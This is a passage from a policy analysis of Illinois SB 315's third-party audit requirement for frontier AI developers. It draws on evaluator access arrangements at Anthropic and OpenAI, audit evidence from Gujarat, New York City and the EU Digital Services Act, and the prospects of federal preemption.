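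The closest examples are outside reviews of a company's own risk assessments. METR, a nonprofit, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts this review among the first AAL-1 audits, a classification that implies a limited engagement focused on one system. METR has since worked on several reviews of Anthropic's later Risk Reports, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has published a pilot review of one of those reports. Outsiders also reviewed OpenAI's safety work for gpt-oss, a model whose weights the company published.

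These reviews consider whether the evidence supports the company's view of the danger, which isn't the question in SB 315. In the example, a reviewer might judge whether a score of 88 percent was safe without checking whether staff ran the test before the release.

Anthropic's own policy requires outside review only in limited cases. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, which explains the February 2026 version, the company must get an outside review if a model meets a very high bar for capability and the Risk Report has significant redactions. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from management, the power to request a review and approve the reviewer, a safeguard that SB 315 lacks.

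### What embedded evaluators show about access

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and both companies later signed the voluntary White House Accord. The arrangements since then show that a developer can give outsiders far more access than most evaluators have had, and that the terms are hard to negotiate.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly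 defined redactions, which METR may question publicly. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August report, needs approval to publish.

Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The dispute matters for SB 315 because information a company regards as a trade secret may also be evidence of risk. Unlike METR, an SB 315 auditor has no explicit right to contest a redaction publicly.

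OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, on 16 November. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

A dispute at OpenAI also illustrates the risk that employees will hold back. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that the company had fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account and said it was committed to working with outside assessors.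 If staff do share that fear, an auditor who relies on interviews might not get full answers.

METR's embedded team can follow events as they happen and investigate risks that no rule anticipated, which an annual auditor may miss. But the arrangement is voluntary, and the team doesn't have to check every duty in section 10 or certify a result. If METR reported that a new model was safe, Anthropic would still need an auditor to report on whether the company had complied with the act.

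### Who could do the work in 2028?

Homewood and colleagues rated six kinds of firm. Three of their criteria were these:

| Type of firm | Examples | AI expertise | Experience of compliance reviews | Ability to handle sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large accounting firms | Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC | Low | High | High |
| AI evaluators | METR, Apollo Research | High | Low | Medium |
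| Security auditors | NCC Group, IOActive | Low | Medium | High |
| AI auditors | BABL AI, Holistic AI | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Consultancies | McKinsey, Accenture | Low | Low | High |
| Law firms | Latham & Watkins, Freshfields | Low | Medium | Medium |

No type of firm scored high on all three. The scores are the researchers' judgments from 2025, and some are already dated. METR has since gained experience reviewing company documents, and Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is working with Anthropic on evaluations.

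The obvious solution is a partnership between an accounting firm and an evaluator. The firm could plan the audit, sample the records and sign the report, while the evaluator judged whether the May version of a model needed a new test. SB 315 seems to allow this, since an auditor can show competence through experience of contracting with safety experts. Homewood and colleagues warn that shared reviews can blur accountability, so the partners would need to agree who was responsible for what.

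Security auditors would be most useful for checking how developers protect model weights, but some may not be independent enough. Google owns Mandiant, a well-known security firm, so Mandiant couldn't audit Google, and Google's rivals would be unlikely to want it to see their secrets.

Law firms are experienced at internal investigations, and in many places legal privilege can keep their findings confidential. Privilege is less useful for an audit whose results the client has to publish.

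AVERI doesn't plan to become a large auditor. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank that plans pilot audits.

### Are there too few auditors?

The number of audits should be small. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 developers with published safety frameworks. This gives only a rough idea of how many developers SB 315 covers, since some of the 12 may fall below its thresholds and a company without a framework may exceed them.

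If each of 12 audits took ten people four months, the total would be 480 person-months, or 40 people working full-time for a year. A large accounting firm could supply that many people by itself, but few of them would know much about frontier models. Evaluators with that knowledge are mostly small nonprofits, and developers already want them for other work. If all 12 companies also hosted a team as large as METR's at Anthropic, that would take another 72 people, many of them from the same pool.

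Even a team of six may be too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and argues that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. His objection applies more strongly to an open-ended search for risks than to a compliance audit, in which the auditor can check a sample of releases against a written rule.

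The small number of companies also limits how much firms can earn by training new auditors. Twelve audits a year at $1 million each would bring in $12 million, divided among all the audit firms. Homewood and colleagues doubt that such a small market would attract the large accounting firms, particularly given the risk to their reputations. SB 315 at least guarantees some paying customers, which voluntary evaluation has lacked. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators needed "a viable business model".

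Opponents of the Illinois bill were therefore right that few organizations are ready to do a complete audit, but the work requires a modest number of people, and developers have until 2028 to find them. Hiring would do less to solve the lack of an agreed audit method.

The first audits may help establish how this work is done, because SB 315 requires each report to describe the auditor's methods and the information reviewed. Later auditors could copy the better approaches, and a court could consider those approaches when deciding what "best practices" means. But developers will hire the first auditors, so an undemanding approach could also become generally accepted.

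## Do audits required by law change what companies do?

Audits required by law can change what companies do, but the best evidence comes from a trial in which the companies neither chose nor paid their auditors. No SB 315 audit has taken place yet, so the evidence comes from factories in India, employers in New York City and large online platforms in the European Union. The platforms hire their own auditors, as developers will in Illinois, and it is much harder to show that their audits have made a difference.

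### A randomized trial in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether changing the auditors' incentives would lead to more honest reports and cleaner plants.

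The old system's rules were already stricter than SB 315 in some ways. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could ban auditors who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants still chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the results. Plants paid about $480 for the average audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly $800, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

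The researchers and the regulator ran the trial at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly placed 233 plants in a treatment group and left the other 240 under the old rules. For two years, the treatment group had a different system:

1. The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund, whatever she reported.
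3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a recheck but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The auditors whose readings came closest to the rechecks earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate earned about $700.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at some of the plants under the old rules. About 56 percent of those readings were within the legal limit, but auditors had reported about 85 percent as within it. In the treatment group, this gap of 29 percentage points was only about 5 points, or roughly 80 percent smaller. Audit firms that worked in both groups also reported more honestly in the treatment group, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining the new system.

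The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower in the treatment group. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, a difference of that size would be about 43 milligrams per liter, compared with an average of 191 and a legal limit of 30. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few very dirty plants under the old rules raised the estimate, which fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

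The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in over 70 percent of cases when readings were more than 10 times the limit, but in under 10 percent when they were less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits seem to have worked because they gave the regulator information it was willing to act on.

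SB 315 has none of the four features in the treatment. The developer chooses the auditor and pays them, nobody has to recheck any of the auditor's work, and nobody rewards the auditor for accuracy. The trial can't show which feature Illinois most needs, because the researchers introduced the first three together. They added the bonus for accuracy a year later, and reported pollution in the treatment group jumped then. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the comparison wasn't randomized. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the features depend on each other. For example, rechecks alone would give auditors only a weak incentive to be accurate, because a reputation for leniency would still help them get hired.

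The results may not fully apply to AI developers. A second wastewater reading can be compared with the first, but two competent auditors could disagree about whether a late safety test was a material deviation from a developer's framework. Rechecks would work better for simple facts, such as the date in a test log. A frontier developer's systems also take longer to understand than a factory's drains, so randomly assigning a new auditor every year could be wasteful. The researchers suggest assigning auditors for longer in complex settings.

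They also think reputation may discipline auditors better in a market with only a few firms, and the market for frontier audits will probably have only a few. But they add that US experience suggests even very concentrated markets need oversight. Their trial lasted only two years, so it can't rule out that auditors and recheckers would eventually have started colluding.

### New York City let employers decide whether they were covered

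Around 30 percent of the Gujarat plants submitted no audit in a given year, although the regulator could close them for it. Those plants usually claimed that the requirement didn't apply to them. Employers in New York City have been able to make that claim even more easily.

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), an employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have had a "bias audit" of each tool within the past year. It must also publish the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

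The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest one. If a tool selects 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. Under a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination, according to AI Audits USA, a vendor's website. This kind of audit tests the tool itself, so it is closer to a model evaluation than to a compliance audit.

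For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites and job listings of 391 employers. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice for candidates. Some of the employers may not have used a tool the law covers, so the study can't show that most of them opted out of complying, which is what the legal news service Law360 reported.

The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human decision-making, and the employer is the first to judge whether it does. Suppose a company uses software to score 2,000 applicants, and a recruiter then reads the 100 highest-scoring applications. The company might decide that the recruiter makes the real decision and so no audit is needed. Reid Skibell, a lawyer, told Law360 that an employer can "unilaterally opt out" by deciding that the law doesn't apply. Someone who finds no audit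 on a company's website can't tell whether the company broke the law, considered itself exempt or never used such a tool. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

This discretion may also make the published results better than the results would be for all the tools in use. Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8. Those tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result also had a strong reason to conclude that the law didn't cover its tool.

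For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in the New York audits. They found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so much that most companies considered their own tools exempt. Auditors had trouble getting data from employers and software vendors, and the interviewees disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. SB 315 handles access better because it gives the auditor a right to the materials she reasonably needs.

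The city's enforcement did little to correct employers' judgments. In December 2025, the state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, published a review of the law's first two years. The comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized how the city agency handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to AI Audits USA.

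The agency had particular difficulty when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the comptroller's announcement (republished by a local blog, 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). Employers that ignored the law completely were therefore among the hardest to catch. The agency has since promised to enforce the law more proactively.

The New York evidence is about whether audits happen at all. Neither the count of employers nor the comptroller's review measured whether employers that commissioned audits went on to hire more fairly.

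SB 315 leaves companies less room to exempt themselves. It sets numerical thresholds for computing and revenue, and so few companies exceed both that people would notice if a well-known one published no audit. But no official has to decide which companies are covered. The state's public list will include only developers that have filed a disclosure statement, so a lesser-known company that wrongly considers itself exempt may be missing from it.

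A developer in Illinois has more discretion over what the auditor can check, because it writes its own framework.

### The EU's audits of large platforms

The audits most like those in SB 315 are required by the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Under Article 37, online services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year (Google, *DSA Audit Implementation Report*, 2025). The auditor rates compliance with each duty as positive, positive with comments or negative. For either of the last two ratings, the auditor recommends changes and the company publishes a response. The European Commission, which enforces the rules for these services, receives the full report even if the public version is redacted.

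KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG audits some of the platforms itself, so it has an interest in the audit system's reputation.

| Result | First round, late 2024 | Second round, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with published audits | 19 | 23 |
| Duties rated positive | 72% | 79% |
| Duties rated positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
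| Duties rated negative | 11% | 6% |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |

Most services failed overall in both rounds of Digital Services Act audits because a single negative rating can be enough for a negative overall opinion. In the second round, only the adult site Stripchat received a fully positive opinion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

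Some ratings changed a lot between rounds. Negative ratings for manipulative design fell from about 26 percent to 5 percent, and those for explaining how recommendation systems work fell to zero. But negative ratings for promptly telling users what had happened to their reports of illegal content rose from 15 to 43 percent.

It is unclear how much of the overall improvement the audits caused, because there was no group of similar platforms without audits for comparison. The second round also included four new services, and the Commission was investigating several platforms at the same time. The percentages for individual duties leave out cases where auditors reached no conclusion. On content moderation, KPMG found that platforms had made short-term corrections but found limited evidence that these would last.

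The third round was still coming out at the beginning of December 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that Pornhub's auditor again found the site didn't comply with the rules on protecting minors. In that case, at least, an earlier bad report hadn't been enough to solve the problem.

#### What auditors did without a clear standard

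The DSA's vaguest duties are in Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as risks to public health or elections. Like SB 315, these articles let the company work out much of the detail. In the second round, auditors reached no conclusion on the main risk duties for 17 to 18 percent of services. Across the reports, the reasons auditors gave for reaching no conclusion were open Commission investigations or insufficient evidence. KPMG does not list the lack of a standard to apply among those reasons, although an auditor could reasonably refuse to reach a conclusion on that ground.

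Without a standard, auditors mostly checked procedures. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 reports from the first round of DSA audits. It found that auditors checked whether platforms had documented a process for assessing risks and linked each risk to a precaution, and that most of the auditors' conclusions were favorable.

For example, a platform must do a new risk assessment before launching a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search each recommended a clearer internal policy on when to do this. None of them identified a particular launch that should have had an assessment, which would have meant deciding what "critical" meant.

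Platforms set some of the compliance benchmarks themselves, according to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms' audit reports and found that auditors varied widely in how they documented the duty to let influencers label paid content.

An SB 315 auditor could treat a promise of "appropriate" security the same way, by confirming only that the developer has a written security policy.

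#### X replaced a critical auditor

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one in the first round to give negative ratings on managing systemic risk. Among other gaps, it found that X hadn't properly assessed how its recommendation system and advertising affected those risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on the subject, arguing that they might conflict with the outcome of the Commission's open investigation.

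X then hired a different firm, BDO, for the second round. BDO belongs to an industry group that tells auditors, in many cases, not to reach a conclusion on a duty that the Commission is already investigating. BDO followed that guidance, so the second report had no conclusion on duties where FTI had found failures. Albert notes that another researcher, Daniel Holznagel, doubts that the law allows auditors to withhold conclusions this way, but that the Commission had not formally addressed the issue.

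X may have had other reasons for changing firms, and only AliExpress did the same among the other 18 platforms in both rounds. But SB 315 would let a developer do this too. It also has no rule on whether an auditor may withhold a conclusion while the attorney general is investigating.

#### What regulators did with the reports

By January 2026, the Commission had sent platforms 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations under the DSA, according to KPMG. It had concluded three of the investigations, two with binding commitments from the company and one with a €120 million fine against X. The Commission later fined Temu €200 million and AliExpress €550 million, according to *AB'den ChatGPT, Reddit ve Roblox'a sıkı denetim* on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber.

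The audits probably did not lead to these penalties. The Commission opened its investigation of X in December 2023, about a year before the first audit reports came out. Temu hadn't published an audit report by December 2025, five months before its fine. The Commission may still have used the reports as background. It is now evaluating the whole act and aims to finish by November 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

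OpenAI will soon face DSA audits too. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the DSA's stricter rules, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The audits will concern risks such as illegal content and harm to minors, but they could also show how OpenAI treats an auditor who criticizes it.

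### Which design features seem to matter?

The three cases point to five features, but the evidence for them is uneven. Only the first two come from a randomized trial, which tested them together.

| Feature | Illinois HB 3506 (as introduced) and Michigan HB 4668 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the company chooses and pays the auditor (Gujarat, X) | No | No |
| Someone rechecks the auditor's work (Gujarat) | No, but developers must keep test records for five years | No, and developers need not keep test records |
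| Companies can't easily declare themselves exempt (New York) | Partly: thresholds depend on spending on computing | Mostly: thresholds depend on computing and revenue, with a public list of developers that file |
| The auditor has clear rules to check against (Gujarat, EU) | Partly: the auditor must report unclear passages | Weak: the auditor need not report unclear passages |
| A regulator sees the findings and can act on them (Gujarat, New York) | Strong: full report on request, fines and court orders | Partly: redacted report and higher fines |

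SB 315 does best on coverage. Illinois's HB 3506 and Michigan's HB 4668, introduced in February and June 2025, do better than SB 315 on records, unclear rules and the regulator's access. Illinois's HB 4705 would also let developers choose and pay their auditors. None of the bills can guarantee that an attorney general will act on a bad report, and whether the regulator acted on bad reports mattered a great deal in Gujarat.

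An audit requirement may also change what companies do before any auditor arrives. Cooley already advises developers to build "audit-ready" governance and to keep consistent records of model evaluations, safety tests, risk assessments and responses to incidents. A company that starts recording the date of every test may notice on its own that one was late. But the European experience suggests that companies could mainly improve their paperwork.

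Rechecks may be the easiest of SB 315's missing features to add, because developers could keep choosing their own auditors. In Gujarat, the colleges repeated a fifth of the readings, which is much cheaper than repeating a fifth of the audits in full. If an SB 315 auditor had examined ten model releases, a second reviewer working for the state could check the logs for two of them, chosen at random. Developers would have to keep those logs. The state would also need the power to ban auditors whose work failed the recheck. Otherwise, developers could still hire them for their reputation for leniency.

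## Could federal law replace the state audits?

Federal law could replace the Illinois audit if Illinois accepted a federal audit instead, which SB 315 already allows, or if Congress stopped states from requiring audits. Neither appears to have happened as of early December 2026. The leading bill in Congress, as introduced, would have blocked state audits, but one of its sponsors now wants to leave stronger state laws in place.

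### How Illinois could accept a federal audit

Section 17 of the final text from the Illinois General Assembly sets out the process:

1. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency consults the attorney general and designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document on its website.
2. A developer that prefers the federal rules declares to the agency that it will follow them.
3. Illinois then treats the developer as complying with the state act to the extent that it meets the federal rules.
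4. If the developer fails to meet them, the failure violates the state act.

The developer can revoke its declaration and go back to the Illinois rules.

The agency can designate a document only if its incident reporting rules and audit requirements are substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter. The document must also aim to address catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways. The federal audits must cover the developer's catastrophic risk assessment and incident reporting. Illinois's own audit covers only section 10, and the duty to report incidents is in section 15, so a federal audit copied word for word from Illinois might fall short, although "substantially equivalent" gives the agency some discretion.

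The inclusion of guidance documents is also odd, because federal guidance is usually advice and section 17 calls for a document that "requires" audits. Legislators probably meant guidance that lists an audit among the things a company must do to meet it. If so, a federal agency could offer a replacement for the Illinois audit without Congress acting. A developer that opted in would then have a duty under Illinois law to follow federal guidance that is otherwise voluntary.

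The penalties for breaking that duty are less clear. If the developer skipped the federal audit, it would lose its protection on that point, and the attorney general could seek the usual fine for a missing audit. If the federal rules required incident reports within 24 hours, while Illinois generally allows 72, a developer that took 30 hours to report would violate the Illinois act. But the act's list of failures that carry a fine doesn't clearly include that violation.

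The agency probably has no federal law or guidance to designate yet. Congress has not passed a law requiring audits of frontier developers, and no federal guidance seems to include audits as demanding as Illinois's.

### The Great American AI Act and the bill that followed

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. They wanted comments before introducing a bill, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026).

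Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would license independent verification organizations (IVOs). Every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The IVO would check whether the developer's safety framework was adequate and whether the developer followed it, and would report to the center. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the audits would happen twice a year. It calls the IVOs "state-licensed", but the sponsors' summary says the federal center would license them.

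On 23 July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a narrower bill that grew out of the draft. It would require large developers to undergo an audit, and very large ones to undergo both that audit and a second, more demanding check (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act: large developers | FRONTIER Act: very large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
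| Who is covered | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Who does the work | A competent third party | A competent third party | A federally licensed IVO |
| Main question | Did the developer comply with section 10? | Did it comply with its own framework? | Are its framework and precautions adequate? |
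| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | A report at least every six months |
| What the government sees | Redacted report | Unclear | Full report |
| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

The yearly audit is nearly a copy of the Illinois one, with the same competence rule, the same ban on financial interests and the same permission for developers to stop auditors taking notes. It is narrower because the auditor would check only the framework and not the related duties. But it gives the auditor better access, with a right to "personnel" and "systems" as well as records, so she could insist on interviewing the staff who ran a late test.

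The bill also repeats Illinois's confusion over redaction. One clause gives the Commerce Department access to a redacted audit report on request, but another requires a developer that redacts a published document to send the department the full version.

### What the licensed verifiers would do

The check on very large developers would fill several of the gaps in SB 315. In the earlier example, the developer would hold back a model only if it answered more than 95 percent of the pathogen questions correctly. An Illinois auditor would not have to assess that threshold, but an IVO would have to judge whether it was too high. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The IVO and the developer would both have to keep the supporting records for at least five years.

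Her standard would be whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Competent verifiers could disagree about how much medical progress would justify a small chance of a mass poisoning, as they could in any check of adequacy. Federal officials would share some of the responsibility for that judgment, because they would have to approve an IVO's methods before licensing it.

The developer would still choose its IVO, and the IVO would still want to be rehired. But the U.S. House text gives the IVO reasons to be strict that an Illinois auditor doesn't have. An IVO would lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. Officials could also order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, much as the engineering colleges in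 Gujarat repeated auditors' readings, though the bill doesn't require them to do so regularly.

Lawsuits would add little pressure on IVOs. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe unless the plaintiff had clear and convincing evidence that its willful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Immunity might persuade cautious firms to enter a market where one mistake could bankrupt them, but it would also leave the people harmed with almost no claim against a careless IVO.

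### Would the bill end the Illinois audit?

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would probably replace the state audits. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can displace a state requirement by saying so in a statute. The Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits and incident reporting. Illinois could argue that an audit requirement already on the books isn't "new", but that argument looks weak because the ban covers enforcing laws as well as adopting them.

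Some related state rules could stay in force even if federal law replaced the state audits. SB 315's whistleblower protections fall outside the three areas. California's registry might also stay in force because it imposes duties on auditors rather than developers.

The June draft would have displaced state laws aimed at AI model development for only three years. Utah state representative Doug Fiefia criticized the three-year ban at a December panel, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The FRONTIER Act as introduced has no end date, so on this point it is worse for the states than the draft he seems to have had in mind.

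The change could also leave some companies without any audit. A developer with $600 million in revenue last year and $800 million in AI development spending over three years would need an audit under Illinois law but not under the federal bill, and Illinois could no longer require one. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would need an audit under the federal bill but not under Illinois law.

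The bill could also leave a period with no required audits, because it delays the first federal audits until a year after enactment but doesn't delay the ban on state rules. If it became law in December 2027, it would block the Illinois audits a month before they were set to begin, and the first federal audits wouldn't be due until December 2028.

#### A floor instead of a ceiling

On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version with "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full text had not come out.

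With a federal floor, somebody has to decide which law is more protective. The Illinois audit covers more of a developer's duties, while the July bill gives its auditors better access to staff and sets much higher fines. A court that compared the laws as a whole might well favor the federal one. If it compared them clause by clause, Illinois could keep the parts of its audit that go further, and developers might have to satisfy both laws. One auditor could probably perform both audits. Illinois could also accept the federal audit under section 17 if the agency found it equivalent.

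Trade groups, which dislike differing state rules, would get less from a federal floor than from the original ban. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the December panel that "a harmonized national approach" was what mattered. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, argued there that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. Companies would then have less reason to complain about the states, since few state laws would add anything to the federal one.

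#### The bill's prospects

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the bill has not become law by then, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

The next Congress will be quite different. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Ted Lieu, who will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat, is drafting his own bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure, which would also set a federal floor. He would reject a bill that made federal standards a ceiling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Some Republicans dislike a ceiling too. Representative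 Chip Roy of Texas called federal preemption a "non-starter" in response to the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

President Trump could still veto a bill, and the Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities they would need to override him on their own. The White House has been skeptical of strict requirements on AI companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). A law that only blocked state audits would be hard to get through the new Congress, and Trump might veto one that only added federal audits. A compromise is possible, but the Illinois audits could easily begin before Congress reaches one.

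### Can the president block state audits without Congress?

An executive order instructs federal officials and doesn't by itself cancel a state statute. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI rules ineligible for part of the money in a federal broadband program.

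The task force can sue Illinois, but it would have to persuade a judge that SB 315 conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law. Until a court blocked the act, developers would still have to hire auditors. If federal officials decided that SB 315 was onerous, Illinois could lose broadband money, but the audit requirement would stay in place unless state legislators repealed it.

On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The theory also looks hard to apply to SB 315, because there is no federal scheme for auditing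 frontier developers that SB 315 could conflict with.

Even without a court ruling, a state that fears a long lawsuit or the loss of federal money might well weaken its law. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's law. Before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a milder one that EPIC said removed "many important safety and testing requirements", though Colorado may have had other reasons for the change.

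Broadband Breakfast's late-November account of these moves mentions no lawsuit or funding decision aimed at SB 315. Illinois may be a less attractive target than Colorado, because OpenAI and Anthropic supported its bill. The audits also don't start until 2028, so the administration has little reason to hurry.

### The White House Accord

The president has also sought voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to NDTV Profit's report on the signing (2026). The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), described commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

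The accord overlaps with Illinois's SB 315, which also requires an outside auditor and an assessment of internal controls. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. A company that dismissed its auditor would break its promise under the accord and might embarrass itself. Under SB 315, the Illinois attorney general could also seek a fine.

The companies also have more say over what the outsiders examine and publish. The agreements OpenAI signed in November to fulfil the accord may give its assessors better access than an Illinois auditor would get. But they don't replace a yearly report on section 10 compliance, which the developer must publish at least in redacted form.

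The accord is unlikely to qualify as a substitute under section 17. It is an agreement between the president and six companies, not a federal law or regulation, and it would be hard to classify as a guidance document. Even if Illinois accepted that classification, the accord would need rules on incident reporting and audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. Signatories that meet the Illinois act's thresholds will therefore probably still need an auditor under the act in 2028.
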